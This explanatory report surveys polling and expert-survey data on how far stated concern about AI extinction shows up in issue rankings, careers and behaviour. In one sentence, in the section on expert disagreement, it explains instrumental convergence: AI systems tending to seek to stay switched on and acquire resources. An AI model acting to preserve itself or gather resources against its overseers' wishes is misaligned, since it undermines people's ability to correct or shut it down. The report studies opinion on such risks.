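# Why stated concern about AI catastrophe rarely shows in votes, careers and daily life

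## What is the gap, and how is each side of it measured?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), "catastrophe" usually means human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control over AI systems with consequences nearly as bad. Many AI researchers think there is a real chance of such an outcome, and large shares of the public tell pollsters that they worry about it. Yet few voters put AI among their leading political issues, and few people change their jobs, savings or plans because of the risk. Psychologists found a similar gap during the Cold War. Fiske's *People's Reactions to Nuclear War* reviewed the discrepancy between the horrors people believed a nuclear war would bring and how little they felt or did about it.

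The starkest figures for AI come from a national poll of 3,008 registered voters that the American magazine The Argument ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026 and reported in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% of voters thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI, but only 6% listed AI as one of their top two issues. Voters who thought extinction likely but did not list AI made up 25% of the sample.

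Those three numbers are enough to fill in a small table, in percentages of all voters.

| | Lists AI in top two | Does not list AI | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks extinction likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Everyone else | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of the voters who think extinction likely list AI (2 in 27), compared with about 5.5% of everyone else (4 in 73). If the two answers were unrelated, we would expect 1.6% of voters (6% of 27%) to be in the top left cell, and about 2% are. So the belief that AI will probably wipe out humanity hardly helps to predict whether a voter treats AI as a priority.

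This calculation is imprecise because The Argument rounds its percentages to whole numbers, and subtracting one rounded number from another magnifies the error. The 2% could be anything from 1% to 3%. If it is 1%, voters who expect extinction list AI about half as often as other voters (roughly 4% against 7.5%). If it is 3%, they list it about three times as often (11% against 3%). Sampling error widens the range, since 2% of this sample is about 60 people. Despite the rounding, at least about nine in ten of those who think extinction likely leave AI out of their top two.

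"Don't care" overstates this. A voter who ranks AI third, behind the price of food and the state of democracy, isn't counted in the 6% but still cares about it. Lakshya Jain, who directs political data at The Argument, offers a milder reading, that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see AI's effects in their own lives. That explanation may be right, but these three percentages are also consistent with several others.

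### Rating, ranking and open questions

The poll compares stated concern with salience. Stated concern is how likely or worrying people say an outcome is when surveyed. Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much weight people give it against other issues, for instance when voting.

Pollsters mostly measure stated concern with rating questions about a single issue ("How concerned are you that AI will end humanity?"). They measure salience with either ranking questions, in which respondents choose among several issues ("Which two issues matter most to you?"), or open questions. Open questions offer no list, so respondents have to think of the issue themselves.

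Several American pollsters ran surveys in June 2026, so responses to different types of question can be compared within a few weeks of each other. Agreement is highest when a question asks about AI on its own. In AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), an online survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, 84% agreed that there is a serious risk of losing control of powerful AI systems and that Congress should address it. That question combines two claims and is easy to agree with. When the same survey asked whether people felt more excited or more concerned about AI, 56% chose concerned. It also found that 74% expected AI to become more important politically.

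Few voters pick AI when they have to choose among issues. In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 1,012 voters chose the biggest and second biggest issues facing the country from a list of 16. AI was the first choice of 1% and the second choice of 3%, while cost of living got 46% across the two choices. Yet in the same survey, 43% said AI would on balance do humanity more harm than good.

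When pollsters ask people to name problems without giving them a list, AI hardly appears in the results. In Gallup's *June Wave 1* (2026), a telephone survey of 1,001 adults who could name as many problems as they liked, 26% named "The government/Poor leadership" and 14% named the cost of living. Gallup has no separate category for AI, and less than half a percent gave answers in the nearest one, "Advancement of computers/technology". Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters an open question in the same month, and its results have no AI category either. Any mentions of AI must therefore be counted under another heading, perhaps among the 6% marked "other".

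The pattern also appears outside the United States. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that respondents ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. According to the same paper, around 60% of respondents in various polls are concerned about losing control of AI.

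Some of the drop from rating to ranking is arithmetic, because a respondent can rate ten issues as very worrying but can choose only two when asked for two. On a list like Echelon's, the average issue would get about 12%. AI's 4% is low even by that measure, but it is much closer to 12% than to 84%.

### What the "most important problem" question measures

Gallup's open question is "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" George Gallup devised it in the 1930s, and Yeager, Larson and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Americans' Issue Priorities*, counted more than 450 surveys that had asked it since 1950. Political scientists have long treated the answers as a direct measure of salience.

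The best-known criticism of that habit is *On the Salience of Political Issues* (Wlezien 2003), a working paper whose journal version appeared in 2005. Wlezien argues that the answers mix importance (I) with how much of a problem the issue is (P). Importance is the weight a voter gives to an issue when judging candidates, and P is how far what the voter gets falls short of what the voter wants. If each runs from 0 to 1, the product I × P is the extent to which an issue counts as an important problem. A respondent who may name only one problem names the issue with the largest product.

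Suppose a voter gives AI an importance of 0.9 but sees little going wrong with it so far, so P is 0.1. The product is 0.09. The cost of living matters less to this voter in principle, at 0.5, but it is going badly, so P is 0.9 and the product is 0.45. The pollster records "cost of living" and does not record the importance the voter gives AI.

So mentions of one issue can fall merely because another has got worse. Wlezien tested this on Gallup's answers for 1973 to 2000, using an index of leading economic indicators to measure economic trouble and Americans' net dislike of Russia to measure the threat from abroad. When the economy weakened, economic mentions rose, and mentions of foreign and other problems together fell by almost the same amount. The two indicators accounted for about 73% of the variance in economic mentions, just under 60% in foreign ones and 68% in the rest. Changes in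 how important people think each issue is can explain at most the remaining variance, and some of that is survey error. The exact percentages deserve little weight because they rest on 28 yearly observations and two rough indicators, but the evidence that one issue crowds out others is stronger.

Technology barely registered in Gallup's June 2026 survey, in which 72% of Americans said the economy was getting worse and 67% said gasoline prices had caused their household hardship. Competition from these more immediate worries probably explains part of AI's near-zero result.

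The word "today" in the question also leads it to understate concern about future threats. In September 2009 Yeager and colleagues randomly assigned some 900 American adults to four versions of the question. In the traditional version, 1% named global warming or the environment. The share rose to 7% when the question was about "the world" instead of "the country", and to 14% when it was about the world "in the future". When the question asked for the most serious problem the world would face if nothing were done to stop it, the share reached 25%, more than for any other problem. Mentions of the economy and unemployment fell from 49% in the first version to 10% in the last. A telephone survey two months later compared the same two versions and found 2% and 21% for global warming or the environment.

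In the telephone survey, 24% of people who wanted a lot or a great deal of federal effort on such future problems named global warming or the environment, compared with 11% of those who wanted less. This partly answers the objection that "if nothing is done" prompts people to name the worst thing they can imagine, whether or not they want anyone to deal with it. The 2026 questions from Gallup and Echelon asked about "today", and Napolitan's asked about "right now", so a voter who expects AI to be deadly in fifteen years could answer all three truthfully without mentioning it.

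Researchers have had little success finding a better measure. Jennings and Wlezien (2011), in *Distinguishing between most important problems and issues?*, found that asking for the most important "issue" instead of "problem" changes little, since the answers still mostly track how badly things are going. Johns (2010), in *Measuring issue salience in British elections*, adds that some respondents take the question to mean what matters to them, and others what seems to top the national agenda. In the 2005 British campaign, people often named the prominent issues without knowing much about them. Wlezien reports that asking people to rate the importance of each issue from "very" to "not at all" barely separates one issue from another. Some researchers also doubt that any measure of stated importance predicts votes well, according to Good Authority, a site where political scientists write for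 general readers.

Wlezien suggests watching what people do. For AI, that means votes, careers, money and daily habits, but measuring these presents a different difficulty.

### From a general belief to a particular act

Even with a perfect measure of salience, some gap between stated concern and conduct would be normal. In 1977 the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein reviewed a large body of research in which attitudes had often predicted behaviour poorly. They attributed much of this to mismatched measures. On their account, any act has four elements: the action, its target, its context and its time. An attitude predicts an act well when the measures of both match on these elements, and poorly when the attitude is general and the act is specific. Psychologists now call this the compatibility principle.

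How specific a question is can greatly affect how well people's answers predict their behaviour. In a 1979 study, Andrew Davidson and James Jaccard measured the same women's attitudes to birth control in general and to using the contraceptive pill over the next two years. The general attitude correlated at only 0.08 with whether they used the pill in that period, while the specific one correlated at 0.57.

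"Extinction from AI is likely" is a very general survey answer. It names no action, occasion or date, and it expresses a belief about the world rather than an attitude to doing anything. The AIPI statement that 84% accepted comes a little closer, but it concerns action by Congress. The acts on the other side of the gap are specific, such as voting for one House candidate over another in November or turning down a job offer from an AI company. Ajzen and Fishbein would have predicted a weak link between such general answers and such specific acts on any topic. A fairer test would ask people whether they intend to vote against a candidate who opposes safety rules for AI, and then find out whether they did.

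The principle explains part of the gap. Researchers can use it to choose questions that will predict an act, but it doesn't explain why so few of the people who think extinction is likely form a specific intention to act.

### Four candidate explanations

Four answers to that question recur, and each makes predictions that evidence could contradict.

1. Cheap answers: saying "likely" costs a respondent nothing, so the reply may be a guess, or a way of expressing dislike of technology companies. If so, the percentages should swing with the wording of the question and shrink when respondents have a reason to be accurate.
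2. Beliefs not really held: people may repeat in all sincerity that AI could end humanity, much as they repeat other things they have heard, and draw no conclusions from it. Their answers should then stay fairly stable from one survey to the next, while their expectations about pensions, children and careers take no account of extinction.
3. Avoidance: the belief is real and frightening, and people keep their attention away from it. They should then turn down information about the risk even when it is free and useful, and those whom the thought distresses most should do so most often.
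4. Real belief with little reason to act: believers may see no vote, purchase or change of job that would alter the odds, and so carry on as before. Action should then appear once something effective is on offer, and should be commonest among people with some influence over the outcome.

More than one of these explanations can be true. The 25% in The Argument's poll are some 750 people, who may have different reasons, and one person can both half-believe something and prefer not to think about it. Earlier writers lean toward different explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues emphasize avoidance, arguing that people push away messages that remind them of death. Fiske links antinuclear activism to a sense of political efficacy, the feeling that one's own efforts can change policy. That link fits better with the idea that most believers see little reason to act.

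The explanations also apply to different parts of the gap. Having little reason to act may explain why someone who fears extinction still pays into a pension. It does less to explain the 6% figure, because naming AI as a top issue in a survey takes no more effort than calling extinction likely, and a voter who feels powerless can do both. Easy replies, hollow beliefs, avoidance and Wlezien's crowding-out therefore have to explain more of the ranking answers, while the lack of anything useful to do matters most for votes, careers and savings, where acting on the belief means giving something up.

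## What risk of catastrophe do AI researchers and forecasters state?

AI researchers have answered surveys about catastrophe since 2016, and their estimates depend heavily on how the survey defines catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late 2025 survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. It used the Delphi method: the experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and revised their answers over three rounds. They thought that if governments and companies carry on as they are, 18 of the 24 risks each have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the figure was 21.5%. Even assuming some practical safeguards, the experts put five risks above 10%.

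These estimates include outcomes far less severe than extinction. An outcome counted as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion, or did civilization-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Hurricane Katrina exceeded the cost threshold in 2005. An expert could give a high estimate while thinking of a very expensive cyberattack, and Saeri and colleagues concede that panelists may have focused on one kind of harm because it was easy to quantify.

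The main source on extinction risk specifically is still a 2023 survey by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. The group ran another wave in 2024, but its October 2025 *FAQ* on methods still listed the results as "coming soon". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) used the 2023 answers to compare human researchers with 241 language models.

### The AI Impacts surveys

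The 2022 wave had 738 respondents, all of whom had published at one of two leading machine-learning conferences. For 2023, AI Impacts added four more venues, reached 18,459 working email addresses and got 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. It paid respondents, and its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk.

In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), each respondent saw one of three versions of an extinction question, chosen at random. The basic version asked how likely it was that "future AI advances" would wipe out humanity, or take away its power in a way about as lasting and serious. The second replaced "future AI advances" with "human inability to control future advanced AI systems". The third kept the basic wording and added "within the next 100 years".

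Almost everyone also answered a separate question about the long-run outcome if machines one day do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100% probability among outcomes ranging from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

| What respondents estimated | 2022 median | 2022 mean | 2023 median | 2023 mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or disempowerment from AI advances | 5% | 15.7% | 5% | 16.2% |
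| The same, from inability to control AI | 10% | 20.5% | 10% | 19.4% |
| The same, from AI advances within 100 years | not asked | not asked | 5% | 14.4% |
| Extremely bad outcome, if machines outperform people at every task | 5% | 14% | 5% | 9% |

The medians did not change between the two waves, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in between. They did change with the wording. People who saw the wording about losing control of AI gave a median twice as high, even though losing control is only one of the ways in which AI advances could destroy humanity and so cannot be the likelier event. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 3.2-point difference between the 2023 means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is unlikely to be chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the outcome easier to imagine.

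The question about extremely bad outcomes drew the lowest mean answer. It should have drawn higher answers than the others, because it assumes very powerful AI and includes disasters short of extinction. Respondents had to divide 100% among good and bad futures, which probably reminded them that every point they gave to disaster had to come from other outcomes.

It is also unclear which outcomes respondents had in mind. AI Impacts included "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in the question to cover outcomes that effectively end humanity even if some people survive. It now says that literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability, since some respondents mentioned other disasters in their written comments. Newspaper headlines about a "5% chance of extinction" leave out these other outcomes.

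### Why the same answers give different headlines

Suppose ten researchers answer 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80%. The median, the midpoint of the ranked answers, is 5%. The mean is 16.3%, because the two highest answers make up 120 of the 163 percentage points. Four of the ten answers are at least 10%. A journalist could therefore truthfully write that the typical researcher sees a 1 in 20 chance of extinction, that researchers on average see about a 1 in 6 chance, or that four in ten see at least a 1 in 10 chance. These invented answers closely match the real answers to the basic question, which had a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

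The median is the best guide to what an ordinary researcher thinks, and a few careless answers hardly affect it. But it doesn't reflect how worried the most worried people are. If the 80% in the example became 20%, the median would stay at 5% while the mean fell to 10.3%. Someone who trusts every answer equally and wants to calculate expected harm needs the mean. However, some people type "50%" when they have no idea, and those answers count in the mean as considered judgements that extinction is as likely as not.

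Respondents tend to give round numbers, so a count of people above a threshold can change depending on whether it includes those who gave exactly that number. In the example, four people gave "at least 10%" but only three gave "more than 10%". Grace and colleagues use both phrases for the same results, which were 38% of respondents for the question about extremely bad outcomes and between 41% and 51% for the three extinction questions.

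### Who answers, and how much they have thought about it

A survey about AI risk may attract people who already worry about it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event, asked a question adapted from the basic AI Impacts one, gave a median of 50% before the event began, ten times the researchers' figure. The wording and answer format differed a little and the event came more than two years later, but most of the gap probably comes from who chose to attend. Similarly, three-quarters of the forecasters in a survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance.

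Enthusiasts clearly did not produce the median risk estimate in AI Impacts' survey by themselves. Only 10.3% of respondents said that the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines were a particular interest of theirs. Among those who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", the median risk of extinction or disempowerment was still 5%. About 95% of those who started the survey finished it, so few sceptics can have left when they reached the questions on extinction. We still don't know what the 85% who never responded think.

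The same result weakens the case for treating 5% as expert judgement. People for whom the topic had come up in a few conversations at most gave the same median as everyone else, so for many respondents the number can't be the product of much thought. This lends some support to the idea that people give such answers lightly. But respondents who had thought about the subject a lot gave similar or somewhat higher figures, so more thought doesn't seem to lower the estimate. Some people who work on the problem full time go higher still. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, according to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*.

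### The persuasion tournament

Survey respondents spend a minute or so on an extinction question, but participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had four months. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and combine predictions, ran the tournament, and Karger and colleagues reported on it in 2023. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting competitions, and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other threats.

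Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. They could revise their forecasts at each stage. The organisers could not pay anyone for being right about extinction in 2100, so on such questions they rewarded persuasive written arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

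At the end of the tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a disaster in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the medians were 12% and about 2%. (The medians for extinction from any cause were 6% and 1%, which *Expert Opinion*, an online summary, mistakenly gives as the figures for extinction from AI.) Individuals disagreed far more than the two groups did. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of answers on AI extinction ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

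The two groups barely changed each other's minds, even though they had months to argue and could earn money by arguing well. So they disagreed not only because one group hadn't heard the other's case. The experts' 3% is also close to the 5% in the AI Impacts survey, which suggests that survey respondents would not have given far lower answers with more time and effort. I would not give this too much weight, though, because experts who volunteer for four months of discussion about human extinction are not a random sample. Karger and colleagues also found that changing the answer format could change college graduates' estimates by a factor of nearly a million.

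In a project the institute published in 2024, eleven people who were worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks looking for the source of their disagreement. The worried group's median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works in general, such as how fast society changes and how well people respond to danger, and few events in the next several years would settle it.

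By 2025 the institute could also check some of the tournament's short-term forecasts, and both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did. This is a reason to distrust the superforecasters' low estimates of long-term risk, but only somewhat, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions was not related to how much long-term risk they saw.

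The institute's newer project is a standing panel whose members completed three surveys between June and November 2025, on AI progress, scientific discovery and social effects. They spent a median of 44 minutes on each, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). The institute reported a 23% probability of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but according to *Introducing LEAP*, an online discussion of the panel, the panelists had estimated how many of their fellow panelists would choose the rapid scenario in 2030 as the best match for reality. The institute reworded its report after critics pointed out that this is not a probability of rapid progress.

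### Do the experts' own priorities match?

We might expect researchers who see a 5% chance of extinction to treat preventing it as urgent, and their answers to rating questions come fairly close to that. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% said that society should give AI safety research more priority than it currently did. The survey defined "safety" broadly enough to include policy research and making models easier to interpret. Respondents also read a summary of the alignment problem, the difficulty of building an AI system that does what people want and not just what they literally asked for. In response, 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems.

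Yet respondents did not generally think that working on alignment today was more valuable than working on other problems in AI. A researcher can consistently believe that a problem is vital and still have little reason to work on it now, if they think it is so hard, or so dependent on systems nobody has built yet, that another year of work would achieve little.

Researchers did not agree on slowing down either. In 2023, 35% said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster progress would. Tech Brew (2025) reported a survey in which four in ten researchers said that AI should not be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% said it should. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) described a survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping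 work on the most advanced systems. Opinion may be moving towards caution, but the surveys' questions differ too much to measure any shift.

Few AI researchers name existential risk as their main worry about AI. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to asking researchers for probabilities, which they argue treats them as having special knowledge of the future and hides how varied their concerns are. In the summer of 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had published AI papers to take a survey, and they analysed 4,260 responses. One open question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of the answers concerned existential risk and 4% alignment and control, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse and 9% for misinformation.

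UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* shows that for nearly all researchers, extinction is not the first worry that comes to mind. It concludes that they are not concerned about the existential threat, but the data don't support that. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5% chance and misinformation is certain may well name misinformation, just as voters name the cost of living. The study also sorted the answers into 51 categories, so an average category would get only about 2%, and existential risk got slightly more. The gap between how people rate a risk and where they rank it exists among experts as well as voters, so ignorance of AI can't be the reason for it.

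Some AI experts might be less concerned about catastrophe because they don't know the arguments for expecting it. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. This is one of the main reasons people give for expecting advanced AI to be dangerous, so many of the 78% agreed that the risk deserves concern without knowing a central part of the case for it. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas, but a single survey of this size can't show whether learning the arguments makes people worry or worried people are more likely to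 read them.

About 2% of the AI research published from 2017 to 2022 was on safety, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University. It counted about 30,000 safety papers, and the number per year roughly quadrupled over the period. The count is several years old and misses work that companies don't publish, so today's share could be noticeably different. The share also depends on what funders and employers pay for, not only on what researchers care about. The 70% who wanted more safety research were saying what society should do, and possibly few of them meant that they would do it themselves.

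## How worried is the public, and how high does it rank AI?

At the start of April 2026, 45% of Americans told the polling company YouGov that they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 46% three years earlier. YouGov has asked nearly the same question since April 2023. Most surveys of opinion about AI capture only a single moment, according to Our World in Data, a site that publishes statistics on global problems.

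### Three years of the same question

YouGov asks how concerned people are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". They can answer very, somewhat, not very or not at all concerned, or say they are not sure.

| Dates of interviews | Americans interviewed | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Early April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
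| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

YouGov ran the first poll shortly after more than 1,000 technology leaders signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing large AI systems. Before the extinction question, the poll mentioned the letter and its warning of "profound risks to society and humanity", which may have alarmed some respondents. YouGov therefore soon ran a second poll, which left the pause until later, listed AI with eight other possible causes of extinction, and did not ask the 10% who called extinction by AI impossible how concerned they were. The result was again 46%, so the earlier questions can't explain the first figure. Both polls still asked about AI ending humanity to people who may never have thought about it.

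AI came fifth of the nine causes. Two-thirds of respondents were concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and as many about a world war, followed by 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. An alien invasion came last, at 25%. Very few Americans are likely to be planning for one, so "somewhat concerned" evidently includes some very mild worries.

Concern had fallen to 36% by late 2024, as reported by MarketingProfs, a trade site for marketers. It then rose from 37% to 43% between March and June 2025, according to YouGov (2025). Polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so two polls need to differ by 5 or 6 points before the change means much. By that standard, both the fall and the rise were real, but there is no sign that Americans were more worried in April 2026 than in April 2023.

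Gallup asked a different question and found a similar pattern. In *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who thought AI did more harm than good was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. AI systems became far more capable over those three years, so neither series seems to show the public updating its estimate of the danger as the technology changes.

The share of people who aren't concerned has changed more. In November 2023, 47% told YouGov (2023) that they were not very or not at all concerned, and 11% were not sure. In the April survey, YouGov's *AI* (2026), those shares were 38% and 18%. Some Americans seem to have moved from being unconcerned to being unsure.

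In September 2026, YouGov reported that concern about AI had risen in both the United States (*Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*, 2026) and Britain (*Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*).

### Who worries

Although the total held steady, concern fell among younger adults and rose among older ones. In April 2023, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30% of those aged 65 and over. In the April 2026 survey, the figures were 43% and 44%. Each group contains only a few hundred people, but sampling error is unlikely to explain changes of 17 and 14 points.

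Over the same period, young Americans became more wary of AI in general. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reports that the share of adults under 30 who felt more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026 in Pew Research Center surveys. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% to 73% in two years. A headline saying that young people are increasingly worried about AI can therefore be true while fewer of them worry about extinction.

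Liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, at 42% and 45%. In the latest figures, from YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has risen to 61% among liberals and barely changed among conservatives, at 44%. YouGov had published these figures by mid-September 2026, so some or all of the interviews may date from that month rather than the summer.

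Several earlier surveys had found no such gap:

- In June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). In previous years Republicans had been the more concerned party.
- In October 2025, Clearer Thinking, which runs studies and builds online tools on reasoning, asked Americans about 16 different worries about AI. Political alignment had no statistically significant effect on how worried people were overall.
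- In April 2026, 52% of Democrats and 48% of Republicans told YouGov that they were concerned about AI ending humanity, a difference well within the margin of error. Independents were the least concerned, at 38%.

One earlier poll hinted at a split. When YouGov asked in February 2026 whether people were concerned that any technology would end the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans said yes. The much wider gap in the latest figures could have opened after April. It could also come partly from comparing liberals with conservatives, which leaves out the many Democrats who call themselves moderates.

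One possible reason for the change is who has been giving the warnings. The consultancy Engagious (2026) tested messages that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found these messages fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

Another explanation is that people see more danger when the other party is in power. Pew Research Center's *Americans See Health Care Costs, Deficit, Inflation as Big Problems* (2026) found that 66% of Democrats called the federal budget deficit a very big problem, up from 35% in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Among Republicans, the figure fell from 71% to 62%. Liberals who distrust Donald Trump's administration might have become more worried about AI for the same reason. That wouldn't necessarily be irrational, since it matters who is in charge during a crisis. But this can't be the full explanation,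 because Republicans' worry about inflation dropped from 80% to 55% over the same two years, while conservatives' concern about extinction did not change.

### Where AI comes among national problems

None of this movement appears in the answers to Gallup's monthly question about the most important problem facing the country. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) lists the answers from January to July. The category for computers and technology, the closest to AI, reached 1% in April and stayed below 0.5% in the other six months. In July, 28% of respondents named the government or poor leadership, 12% immigration, 11% the economy in general and 11% the cost of living.

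Only 1% named unemployment in July, almost as few as named AI, although 79% of Americans in Gallup's other 2026 survey expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. The environment and climate change together also got 1%. These figures fit Yeager and colleagues' finding that asking about problems "today" hides concern about the future. We can therefore infer little about concern over extinction in particular from AI's near-zero score, because people also rarely name job losses, which most of them expect.

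A few more people pick AI when pollsters supply a list, but still only 4% in the Echelon Insights survey and 6% in The Argument's poll.

Blue Rose Research (2026), a polling firm run by David Shor, used a much longer list early in the year. AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues in importance, but it had risen more than any other issue over the previous twelve months. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI ranked above guns, climate change, child care, gas prices and abortion. The same result can support a headline that AI is a bigger election issue than abortion and another that voters put it in the bottom third. An issue that ranks low can still hurt politicians. Lakshya Jain of The Argument notes that polls gave little indication of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans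 in 2022.

Some pollsters still leave AI off their lists of national problems. In April 2026 Pew Research Center asked 5,103 adults how big a problem various issues were for the country, and AI isn't among the 13 issues in its report. The role of money in politics came first, with 74% calling it a very big problem, followed by the affordability of health care (73%) and inflation (66%). Unemployment and domestic terrorism came last, at 36% each.

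We can guess roughly where AI would have ranked on Pew's list. In March, 38% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) that they were very concerned about AI, and another 42% were somewhat concerned. If "very concerned" is similar to "a very big problem", AI in general would have been near the bottom of the list, next to climate change at 39%. In YouGov's April survey, 18% were very concerned about extinction, which would have put it well below everything on the list. The wording differs too much for more than a rough comparison, but the comparison suggests that part of the gap between rating and ranking comes from counting mild concern. The 45% who are concerned about extinction include 27% who are only somewhat concerned, and we would not expect people to rank an issue that only somewhat concerns them among their top two.

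### Other countries

AI does not top the list of national problems anywhere else that pollsters have looked closely. It also ranked low in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 five-country survey (Trippenbach and colleagues), which included Britain.

Gallup's *The World's Most Important Problem* (2026) surveyed about 1,000 people aged 15 and over in each of 107 countries between March and October 2025, according to Axios' *The economy is the world's most important problem, but not America's* (2026). Respondents were asked to name their country's biggest problem, and the most common answers concerned the economy, work, governance and safety. The Daily Beast (2026) reported that in the median country, 23% named the economy and 8% named politics. The United States was one of only nine countries where politics came first.

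Americans may therefore be unusual in which issues they rank highest, but not in ranking AI low. They do seem more worried about AI than most. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026), in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*, compare the United States with 24 other countries and find less concern in many of them. If concern about extinction follows the same pattern, the gap between stated concern and salience could be wider in the United States than elsewhere because more Americans say they are concerned.

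### Which dangers people put first

The April 2026 survey also asked about 15 less extreme effects of AI. The table shows a selection from YouGov, with extinction added for comparison.

| Possible result of AI | Very concerned | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading video and audio deepfakes | 63% | 81% |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 57% | 80% |
| Political propaganda | 56% | 74% |
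| Loss of personal privacy | 54% | 81% |
| Manipulation of human behavior | 53% | 80% |
| Replacement of human jobs | 45% | 76% |
| Harmful weapons | 44% | 72% |
| Stronger social biases | 37% | 65% |
| End of the human race | 18% | 45% |

Each respondent rated ten of the 15 results, chosen at random, and everyone answered the separate question about extinction. Differences of two or three points between neighbouring rows mean little, but extinction is 20 points below the next lowest item. YouGov found a similar order when it asked about technology in general in February, with 84% concerned about misinformation, 83% about privacy and 41% about the end of the human race.

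We would expect this if people weigh how bad an outcome is by how likely they think it is, as the AI researchers who named misinformation before extinction may also have done. Deepfakes already exist, and anyone with a phone has probably seen one.

The second item in the table, a decline in human oversight, could lead to catastrophe if it ended in a permanent loss of control. But many of the 57% who are very concerned about it are probably thinking of smaller problems, such as software that turns down a loan application. People can still support measures that might prevent extinction without fearing it. Engagious found that respondents supported six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, including a "kill switch" for AI in a crisis and stronger export controls on AI chips.

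Jobs rank only eleventh of the 15 by the share of people who are very concerned. They look more important in surveys that ask what people expect. In March 2026, 70% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. Pew's figure, from McClain and Park, was 71% in June, up from 64% in 2024. But people can expect job losses without being very concerned about them, as when a retired person confidently predicts that AI will replace call-centre workers.

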